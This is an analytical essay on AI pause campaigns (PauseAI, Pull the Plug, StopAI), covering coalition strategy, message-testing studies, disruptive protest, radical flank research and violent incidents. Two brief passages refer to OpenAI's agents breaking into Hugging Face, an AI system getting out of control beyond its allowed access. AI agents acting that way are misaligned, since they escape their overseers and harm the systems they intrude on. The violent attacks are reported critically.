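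Pull the Plug thinks campaigners should recruit people with all kinds of objections to AI. Its co-founder, Frieda Lurken, told Transformer that there are "good points on both sides" of the old quarrel between safety campaigners, who fear a catastrophe, and ethics campaigners, who object to harms AI already causes. She thinks the two sides have to work together to make an impact. An illustrator who wants companies to stop copying her pictures and an office worker who wants to keep his job can both want AI to slow down.

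A wide coalition could bring in more people. Some people who worry about AI think the extinction argument is wrong, or suspect that it helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful. One of them wrote in an online discussion that they would never join a movement concerned only with extinction, but would join one about the harms they could already see.

In a discussion of PauseAI's faults, one participant argued that the small measures safety experts favour, such as a register of AI chips, interest hardly anybody outside the field, whereas a translator or a nurse might also welcome a slowdown. If so, a wide coalition would suit a campaign for a pause better than a campaign for audits. The same participant doubted that people worried about extinction could beat the industry on their own, in which case a narrow campaign would lose even if it kept its message undiluted.

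### Allies who want different laws

The participant was replying to a critic who thought PauseAI's alliances showed little political sense. The critic argued that, with so many possible AI laws, a coalition of artists, environmentalists and copyright lobbyists would probably back ones that have little to do with extinction, such as limits on image generators. Some laws might even make things worse, the critic said, because rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would strengthen those companies and hinder the independent groups that study AI models in the open.

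The table gives a rough idea of how far apart the allies are.

| People who object to AI | A law that might satisfy many of them | Likely effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrators and writers | Consent and payment for the use of their work | Raises the cost |
| Parents | Age limits on chatbots that act as companions | Almost none |
| Neighbours of data centres | Limits on a site's size, noise and water use | Delays some of it, or moves it elsewhere |
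| Office workers | Limits on replacing staff with AI | Makes it less profitable |
| People who fear extinction | A treaty against training more capable models | Stops it |

Companies can often give the other groups what they want and keep developing AI. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and it went on training new models.

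A pause would also do little for some of the campaigns' allies. Under the pause Stop the AI Race describes, existing models would stay in use, so an illustrator who has already lost commissions to an image generator would gain almost nothing. Office workers have a better reason to want a pause, because future models probably threaten more of their jobs than today's models do. If PauseAI wants allies who will stay in the coalition when Congress offers a compromise, trade unions look like a better choice than copyright campaigners.

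Some safety researchers also worry about *capture*, in which better-organised interests divert a movement, or the rules it wins, to their own ends. They cite the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to protect the public from railway companies but arguably ended up protecting those companies from competition. AI companies might similarly get seats on the panel that decides which research is safe, then block everyone else's research and exempt their own. PauseAI's leaders accept that this could happen, and rely partly on their single demand to prevent it, a protection that a crowd that has agreed only to "slow down" doesn't have.

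Even so, a campaign can't easily keep out people with other concerns. If the PauseAI Australia director is roughly right that half of the recruits care more about other things, the organisation is already a coalition, even though it has a single demand in its name. The director says that when somebody brings up data centres, volunteers try to stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction. A safety researcher who read this was pleased, and said it was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain.

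### The February march

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug tried the wide approach in London on 28 February 2026. They, Assemble (which promotes citizens' assemblies) and several other groups led about 300 people from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. PauseAI UK was delighted with the result, and writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it and Pull the Plug turned out in equal numbers.

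The speeches had little in common. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies to protect its jobs, its data and its children, and got a loud "no" each time.

The marchers had come for different reasons too. Many brought up data centres and water. One of a trio of picture-book authors and illustrators had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence said he didn't want to promote human extinction. He doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but the speed of progress alarmed him.

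Maxime Fournes told the crowd outside Google DeepMind's headquarters that people with concerns as different as labour, art and democracy had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". PauseAI (2026) went further in its press release, saying the marchers had come to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause.

Little evidence supports the stronger version. Nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers. Of the people Transformer spoke to, a musician called Andy came closest to proposing a policy, and he wanted the authorities to license legitimate uses of AI, which is different from halting research. The press release describes Pull the Plug as wanting to stop the harms of current AI products.

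MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises the coalition's joint statement as asking for binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. The wording about a pause almost exactly matches PauseAI UK's description of itself. Each group seems to have contributed its own demand without having to give anything up.

Fournes's actual claim was milder and is probably true, since people who want faster AI development were unlikely to join the march. But the marchers' agreement is less impressive than it would be among 300 people picked at random, because they had answered an invitation from PauseAI and Pull the Plug.

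PauseAI could learn more by asking people at its next march to choose between two laws. One would halt the training of new models but leave image generators running, and the other would shut down image generators but let training continue. If most of the artists chose the halt in training, that would be evidence for Fournes's view.

The turnout does support working with other groups. PauseAI UK believes that concentrating on future AI lets it grow faster than movements about existing harms. But Pull the Plug was only a few months old in February, and by PauseAI UK's own account it matched the turnout of PauseAI UK, which had been holding protests for much longer. Lurken's experience in Extinction Rebellion must have helped Pull the Plug, but PauseAI UK's belief still looks doubtful.

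### Asking for a citizens' assembly

After the march, Assemble ran a model people's assembly in a church hall in Bloomsbury. People discussed their fears about AI in small groups, and the organisers encouraged them to disagree respectfully. Real Media's *Pull the plug* reported that dozens of participants worked on a movement-building strategy that Pull the Plug would then promote.

The event was meant to let people briefly experience Pull the Plug's main demand, a citizens' assembly. A full assembly usually picks its members by lottery, so that they resemble the country's population, and pays them to deliberate over several weekends. Pull the Plug argues that binding decisions by such assemblies would take back control from "a handful of American tech companies". Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens' assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race?* makes a similar case for an assembly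 of people from around the world.

Critics object that large parts of the public have been badly wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Defenders reply that an assembly doesn't rely on what people already believe, because its members spend days learning about the subject before they vote.

The word "binding" is harder to defend. The British Parliament can't legally commit itself to passing whatever a jury recommends, so a government could only promise to try. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly without filtering them, but then dropped or weakened many. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect, but its recommendations became law only after voters approved a constitutional change in a referendum.

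An assembly might also reject a pause, which would presumably be awkward for PauseAI. But it would test Fournes's claim better than a march would. If a hundred randomly chosen people heard both the industry's case and PauseAI's and still wanted to slow AI development, ministers would find it hard to dismiss them as activists.

### What the message tests found

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigners shouldn't open with extinction. They accept that AI could cause it, but they think people tend to push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that the psychological findings they rely on come from research on other subjects, and that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

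The four researchers tested messages to find ones that campaigns could use. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise people over AI. The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans looked at four randomly drawn messages at a time and chose the most and the least compelling. Each person did this 15 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Messages about existential risk came last overall, ranking last or second-last in most groups and only fourth of six even among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality, the theme closest to corporate power, were also unpopular overall, although people aged 25 to 34 liked them more.

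Because this method ranks themes against each other, a message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last. Respondents also didn't have to do anything afterwards, and worry doesn't always lead to political action. In the focus groups, people who cared deeply about their jobs often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring action. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director had asked donors for $52,750 to test messages in Britain and the United States. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, the group had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter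 had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index seems to compare each harm with the one that did best, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. It also doesn't measure how many more signatures a campaign would get by changing its opening line. According to Transformer, the group also found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, so the harm that frightens people most may not be the one that gets them to act.

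Many ethics campaigners fear that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants in Britain and the United States read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". This suggests that PauseAI's speeches are unlikely to draw attention away from Pull the Plug's concerns.

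| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab | Hoes and Gilardi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults | 10,800 people in both countries |
| Published | November 2025 | March 2026 | April 2025 |
| What they measured | Which messages people found most and least compelling | Willingness to act | Worry about different risks |
| Jobs | First of six themes | 58 out of 100 | Among the immediate harms that worried people more than catastrophe did |
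| Extinction | Last of six themes | 14 out of 100 | Headlines raised worry about catastrophe and left other worries intact |

The two tests of what moves people gave different results for jobs, possibly because the American one didn't include the environment. Their results for extinction were similar despite different methods and countries, which is decent evidence that extinction is a poor opening line for the average stranger.

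But both tests took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when hardly anybody had seen an AI system get out of control. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction message's poor results partly to the lack of any precedent. If they're right, the message might do better now, so the tests should be repeated.

A campaign also depends more on its exceptional recruits than on its average listener. Huck reports that Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer who put her astrophysics degree on hold, believes AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She would probably not have paused her studies over water bills. A message that turns one person in a hundred into a full-time organiser and bores the rest might be worth more to PauseAI than one that collects twenty signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that early warnings of mortal danger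 moved people like them to act, and calling such people unusual.

Jacob Coxon also warned bluntly of extinction, and his warning brought PauseAI a rush of volunteers. But he had just left Anthropic, so the response is weak evidence of how people would react to the same words on a leaflet.

### Starting with jobs or with extinction

PauseAI has used both openings. Its British chapter thinks many people will respond more readily to job losses or killer robots than to extinction, and calls these worries "a good stepping stone" towards concern about extinction. It places them all on one spectrum, which people move along as AI becomes more powerful. The PauseAI campaign behind the thousand or so French emails opened with jobs.

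That campaign has a large potential audience. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people in Britain worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

The jobs campaign depends on the claim that worry about jobs makes people more likely to worry about extinction later. Nobody seems to have shown this. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction doesn't reduce worry about other harms, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes that a general rule, but that is a different claim. PauseAI could test its own by writing to the people who sent the French emails and counting how many would now send one about extinction.

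Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws will develop in a similar way. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide might lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits.

Britain's experience is only partly encouraging. After 14-year-old Molly Russell died in 2017, her father campaigned over what Instagram had shown her. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, and the government has since extended its rules to AI chatbots. The law has grown a lot, but mostly to cover more kinds of harmful content and conduct, and nothing in it would stop a company from training a more capable model.

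By contrast, ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* warns in its first sentence that AI "threatens human extinction", and more than 200,000 people have signed it. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, a milder text for British politicians, also begins with extinction.

In both texts the warning comes from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. García Martínez's briefings work in much the same way. ControlAI states the danger plainly but relies on other people's authority. This might avoid part of the problem Trippenbach and colleagues describe, because a listener who finds the idea absurd still has to explain why these experts believe it. ControlAI also has 45 minutes with each politician, longer than a stranger spends reading a leaflet.

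Signature counts don't show which opening works better. People who prefer to start with everyday harms sometimes compare the London march with a petition that collected over 1,800 signatures against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes a minute, while marching takes most of a Saturday. ControlAI's petition has over a hundred times as many names as the Pennsylvania one, but that comparison is just as unfair because ControlAI recruited nationally and the other campaign recruited in a small town. ControlAI could learn more by showing half of its website's visitors a statement that opens with jobs, then counting how many people from each half go on to write to a politician.

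Honesty also matters in choosing what to say first. Connor Leahy's complaint about "tactical" experts also applies to campaigners who talk about jobs but are thinking mainly about extinction, unless they bring up extinction fairly soon. New volunteers who first hear about it at their third meeting might feel tricked.

Campaigners might avoid some of this by talking about control. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The word also covers many of the London marchers' varied concerns, and it accurately describes what PauseAI fears. The American test had no separate theme for control, so a new test could usefully include one.

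### Keeping both parties

A campaign for a pause in America can't win with one party's votes, whichever message works best. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 290 votes in the House of Representatives and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and Democrats will have far fewer.

Campaigners have tried to keep left and right together. People from both sides signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence, and the Pro-Human Assembly of September 2026 was another attempt to unite them. PauseAI UK says it stays strictly non-partisan by sticking to one issue and using neutral language.

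A wide coalition makes that harder, because allies bring their own politics. In the American message test, warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while messages about inequality did best with people in their late twenties and early thirties. A campaign could print a different leaflet for each group, but it can't stop people from reading leaflets meant for other groups.

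Money may be the grievance that crosses party lines most easily. In June 2026, Trump and Sanders both proposed that the American public should own a stake in AI companies. But public ownership would create a different problem for pause campaigns, because a voter who owns part of OpenAI, even through a government fund, has a new reason to want it to keep growing.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act already looks partisan. Its sponsors, Sanders, Casar and Ansari, are all from the progressive left, so a Republican voter who knows nothing else about the bill can guess which side to take. By contrast, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley of Missouri, and a Democratic one, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. The two senators also want to ban AI companions for children. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on state AI laws from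 a larger bill. Republicans will evidently defy the industry over children or states' rights, but voting for a pause would be a bigger step.

Voters seem less divided by party than their politicians, though AP-NORC's October poll showed a gap between Republican and Democratic voters that the AI Policy Institute's June poll hadn't. Between the two polls, Sanders announced his bill and Trump rejected Dario Amodei's call for pacing, so AI may have started to become a party issue that autumn. But the polls aren't closely comparable, and the gap may already have existed in June.

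Both polls were taken before the midterms and Ansari's call for a pause the next day, so they can't show whether either event has widened the gap. AP-NORC could test this better by asking the same question again in the spring. If Republican concern had fallen well below half by then while Democratic concern held steady, the sponsors would be less likely to find enough Republican votes than they are now.

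In Britain, too, people on both the left and the right worry about AI. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, found that people who have left Labour since the 2024 election are markedly more concerned about AI than those who have stayed. Those who still trust the state to act tend to move to the Greens, while those who no longer trust it tend to move to Reform UK, on the right. This is a problem for PauseAI because someone has to enforce a pause. A former Labour voter who now supports Reform might want AI to slow down as much as a Green voter does, but object to giving a government agency the power to stop it.

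## Disruptive protest and backlash

StopAI and Pull the Plug think companies and governments have ignored polite requests for years, so their members chain doors and interrupt dinners. PauseAI's leaders would rather they avoided these tactics.

### The case for confrontation

The 2023 letter politely asked for a pause and drew tens of thousands of signatures, but the companies went on training. People who favour *direct action*, or protest that disrupts its target, conclude that a company won't change course unless its critics disrupt its work.

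Supporters of disruptive protest think it is the only way for a small group to get noticed. In September 2026, a member of Pull the Plug climbed on a chair at a London AI conference and told the audience that the people in charge of the technology were at best incompetent. A video of the protest got 153,000 likes on Instagram and the Washington Post picked it up, according to a report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Pull the Plug has about 300 members, and a march by all of them would probably have reached fewer people. However, people who liked the video may not have done anything else to support the campaign.

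Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and the British climate group Just Stop Oil, argues that organisers shouldn't worry much about being disliked, because a person who says "I support the cause but hate the methods" has still said they support the cause. This argument applies fairly well to AI, since most people already tell pollsters they want AI development to slow down.

StopAI also makes a moral argument. In a statement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the group claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to life. The same idea justifies breaking a window to get a child out of a burning house. Padlocking OpenAI's door seems a mild response if the company really is about to build something that kills everyone.

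Some activists also choose disruption because they think time is short. PauseAI UK hopes to double its crowds every seven months, which is too slow for someone who expects a catastrophe in two years. Others just need to feel that they are doing something. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt a dinner in London, said she wanted to show people that they don't have to feel powerless.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and marches

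StopAI co-founder Guido Reichstadter first came to San Francisco in 2024, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), and that October the group's members began sitting in front of OpenAI's doors.

In the blockade with the largest consequences, on 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but the protesters refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Officers cut the chain and cited them.

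Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, became the first StopAI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who spoke at PauseAI's Brussels event, testified for her. In June 2026 the jury rejected her necessity defence and convicted her of four misdemeanours. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the four because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and told her to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters.

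Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but it is probably weak evidence of what the jurors thought of AI. A necessity defence usually fails if the defendant had a lawful alternative, and the police had offered her one a few feet away.

She went to jail on 14 August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and news outlets as far away as India covered it. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. The blockade therefore got its widest publicity eighteen months after it happened, because prosecutors pursued the case. By then StopAI was turning its attention to City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", a view PauseAI would share.

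The hunger strikes of September 2025 disrupted only the strikers' own lives. Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi followed his example outside Google DeepMind in London from 5 September. When Dazed visited on the fourth day, Trazzi was sitting in a camping chair facing the lobby, hungry and somewhat tired but energised by the support. In Charles Tilly's terms, a hunger strike shows great commitment but very small numbers.

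Neither company stopped. Trazzi's supporters can point to Demis Hassabis saying "I think so" when asked about a collective pause four months later, but he might have given the same answer anyway. Trazzi then switched to lawful marches under the name Stop the AI Race. The July 2026 march passed the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind while people filmed it from restaurants and balconies. Hindustan Times reported that one marcher, AI researcher Aleesa Carbo, thought demonstrations alone might not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives.

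Pull the Plug prefers to interrupt events. Emma helped to disrupt a dinner for people in the AI industry where a senior Nvidia executive was the speaker. Two activists unfurled a banner and shouted until someone wrestled them out of the door, and Emma filmed it for Instagram.

Larger organisations have started to hold similar protests for other reasons. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has a lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them after two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The climate group Sunrise Movement and a group called QuitGPT organised the occupation to urge politicians to "Dump Big Tech". In her statement, a student organiser talked about jobs, drinking water and bought elections, but didn't ask for a pause.

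### What radicals do for moderates

The *radical flank effect* is the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame the moderates for what the radicals do. StopAI's actions could therefore affect support for PauseAI, even though PauseAI expelled StopAI's founders.

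The best experimental evidence comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Every participant read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the second group's aims and methods varied at random. The second group held marches and teach-ins in the peaceful version, and in the radical version it covered meat lorries in blood and entrails or threw stones at the cars of oil company employees.

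People who read about a radical group liked the moderate group more than people who read about a peaceful one did. In the climate experiment, support for the moderates averaged 73.2 on a 100-point scale among those who read about the radical group, against 69.3 among those who read about the peaceful group. Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event was 53.1, against 48.9. These gains are small compared with the variation in individual answers, which was typically about 28 points or more.

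In the animal rights experiment, radical methods reduced support for the radical group from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. If AI protest works the same way, StopAI would lose about four times as much support as PauseAI would gain.

The effect came almost entirely from radical methods rather than extreme aims. So StopAI's demand for a permanent ban probably doesn't make PauseAI's treaty look more moderate, though the padlock might. Weak evidence also suggests that radical methods help less when the group using them has extreme aims, as StopAI does. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderates barely moved in that condition, from 5.12 to 5.17. But the difference between conditions could easily be chance, and the climate experiment showed a clearer gain.

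Simpson and colleagues note that their design favours a positive effect because people read about one group immediately after the other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June might remember only a general impression that AI campaigners are strange.

A real campaign gave a similar result. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil spent five days blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing on the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had YouGov poll the same 1,415 people just before and just after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. It tended to rise most among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most. The study was published as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson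 and colleagues, 2024).

However, the study did not randomly assign people to hear about Just Stop Oil, and a UN climate summit took place at the same time, so anyone following the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about every climate group. The researchers reply that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policies, which suggests that general climate news wasn't responsible. This is a fair reply, but the finding is discouraging for campaigners who want a law. If anything, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil became slightly less supportive of climate policies, though this could be chance.

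### Marches, riots and rain

Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, so they usually rely on rain, which affects turnout and is random. If two similar towns plan a rally and it rains in only one, later differences between them are probably due to the difference in turnout.

The best-known study of this kind, by Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, examined the Tea Party, the American conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The movement held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Places where it was dry that day had bigger rallies, and later had stronger local groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms. Each extra protester seems to have produced well over one extra vote. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively afterwards.

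Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protest, he used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency. Much of the nonviolent protest was illegal and very disruptive, so his results don't show that marches work better than sit-ins. He found that nonviolent protests received the most sympathetic coverage when police or mobs attacked the protesters.

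*Do protests work?* reviews these two papers and three others, and concludes that peaceful protest probably wins votes. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI US and admitted to hoping for that answer, but still excluded a study of Black Lives Matter from the main analysis because it failed checks designed to catch false effects. Using rainfall to estimate the effect of protests also has a weakness. Neighbouring counties share their weather, so a study of hundreds of counties contains far fewer independent cases than it appears to.

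### How much of this applies to AI

Nobody seems to have directly tested the effect of protests about AI. The best guides are studies of the climate, animal rights and Tea Party movements, but the circumstances of AI protests differ in ways that mostly make a positive flank effect, in which radical groups help moderate ones, less likely.

| In the studies | In the AI campaigns |
|---|---|
| 92% of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil | StopAI is a local group that brings about 20 people to a press conference |
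| People could easily tell Just Stop Oil from Friends of the Earth | PauseAI and StopAI have similar names and overlapping histories |
| The moderate and radical groups in the experiments acted separately | StopAI joined a Stop the AI Race march, and Pull the Plug marched with PauseAI UK |
| Just Stop Oil's blockade held up ordinary drivers | StopAI's blockades mainly held up OpenAI's staff |
| Researchers measured support for a moderate group | Campaigners need votes for a law |
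| Several hundred thousand people attended the Tea Party rallies | The largest AI marches have drawn a few hundred |

Chaining a door at OpenAI disrupts the public less than blocking a motorway does, so it is less likely to provoke a backlash. Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots in April 2022 also caused the public less trouble, and Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies afterwards.

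The confusion over names is more serious, because a contrast effect occurs only if people see two separate groups. A voter who thinks "Pause AI" and "Stop AI" are the same organisation can't see one as moderate compared with the other. Legislators and their staff may be better at telling the groups apart, and might well find a briefing from ControlAI more attractive after a noisy protest outside.

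It wouldn't be hard to test directly whether disruption causes backlash. Pull the Plug could tell a polling company the date of its next big disruption, as Just Stop Oil did. The pollster would ask the same people before and after about Pull the Plug, PauseAI and a bill to pause training. A cheaper version would show a random half of respondents a news report about Kaufmyn's blockade and compare their answers with the other half's. In either version, the pollster should also ask whether people can tell the organisations apart, since that might explain the other results.

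### Dislike of the protesters

People who worry about backlash may fear that the public will dislike the protesters, that violence will discredit everyone associated with it, or that companies and governments will fight back. The evidence on these risks differs a lot, so a campaign could reasonably accept some and refuse others.

Disruptive protesters make themselves unpopular. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" and expects it to trigger "an immune response" from society. He fears that AI companies would call the protesters criminals and use them to turn the public against the whole movement.

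Disruptive protest probably does make people dislike the protesters, but that dislike doesn't seem to extend much to their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a rally with placards or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. Those who read about the blockade thought less of the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

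*Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* (Vandeweerdt) describes a project that collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years and tested 100 of them on members of the public. The preliminary results are mildly encouraging for activists, though each article had only a weak effect.

Some studies found that disruptive protest damaged the cause. After the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race in 2023, polls found a backlash that extended to people's attitudes to animals. The backlash had faded six months later, according to Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*. In earlier experiments, Feinberg and Willer, who also worked on the radical flank experiments, found that extreme protest usually lowers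 support for the movement behind it. These findings can be consistent with the radical flank results, because a movement can lose some goodwill overall while its more moderate groups gain a little.

Polls are only a crude way to check for a backlash against AI protests. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast barely changed between Pew's poll in February and AP-NORC's in the autumn. Between the two polls, a man attacked Sam Altman's house, Kaufmyn went to jail and students occupied a lobby. A large backlash against the cause should have lowered that share, unless the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's warning raised it by about as much.

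The timing of a disruptive protest may therefore matter more than its tone. If a backlash lasts weeks and fades within six months, interrupting a dinner when no vote is near does the campaign little harm, but the same stunt on the day before a close vote in Congress could do a lot.

### Violence and threats

Violence is a much bigger risk. Two incidents involved people who had been in or near these organisations.

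On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after callers told police that StopAI's co-founder Sam Kirchner, then 27, had threatened to go to the company's offices and "murder people". According to Goldman, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader, Matthew Hall, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner the same day because he had missed a court hearing over the blockades, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. He was still missing in April 2026.

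That month Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, allegedly threw the petrol bomb at Altman's house. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined StopAI's forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

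Both organisations condemned the attack. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was on her way to lobby Congress when it happened. When she landed, reporters asked her about a man she didn't know. She called the attempt to link her group to him a smear.

Other attacks in 2026 had no reported link to the pause campaigns. Someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in a protest over data centres. In Montreal, vandals broke windows at the AI institute Mila and a nearby software company and left graffiti about burning data centres. Anarchist and far-left groups claimed attacks on infrastructure in France and Germany.

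Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, blames the campaigners' language. She told Goldman that if prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when an anxious young follower does something extreme. Her argument has some merit, because a person who sincerely believes that a company is about to kill everyone needs a further reason not to use force, and campaigns have to keep supplying one. But if she is right, interrupting dinners isn't the main problem, because her argument applies just as much to PauseAI's lawful marches, Coxon's resignation post, and the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. All of these people could avoid the risk only by keeping quiet about a danger that many of them believe in.

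Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, drew the opposite lesson. She thinks nonviolent organising matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". It is unclear from the two known cases whether she is right. Kirchner went from PauseAI to peaceful lawbreaking and then, reportedly, to talk of giving up nonviolence, which looks like escalation. Moreno-Gama spent time in the forums of both a lawful group and a lawbreaking one, but neither gave him an outlet he wanted.

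Wasow's results suggest that violence could lose the movement votes, but the riots he studied took place in more than a hundred cities, and one petrol bomb isn't comparable. On the other hand, Americans already knew what the civil rights movement was, while an article about the attack may be all that some readers know about PauseAI. This supports PauseAI's strict rule of nonviolence, which StopAI now shares. It also supports having moderators who do more than ban people. Moreno-Gama's question on the StopAI forum was unusual, and a moderator who gets a similar one should probably tell someone.

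### Money, subpoenas and accusations

The AI industry has organised against regulation on a scale that no campaign for a pause can match. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single national framework to replace stricter state laws. The first candidate it publicly targeted was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores promptly used the threat in his campaign publicity.

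Candidates who favour AI safeguards also have industry money behind them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports such candidates and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. Both networks were willing to back Democrats and Republicans, so the Democrats' victory in November doesn't by itself show whose spending was more effective. Win rates can also mislead, because a committee can raise its rate by giving to candidates who were going to win anyway.

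The new Congress's plans suggest that the industry's spending did not free it from political pressure. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and incoming committee chairs have been promising to investigate AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal AI bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than itself, nearly the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

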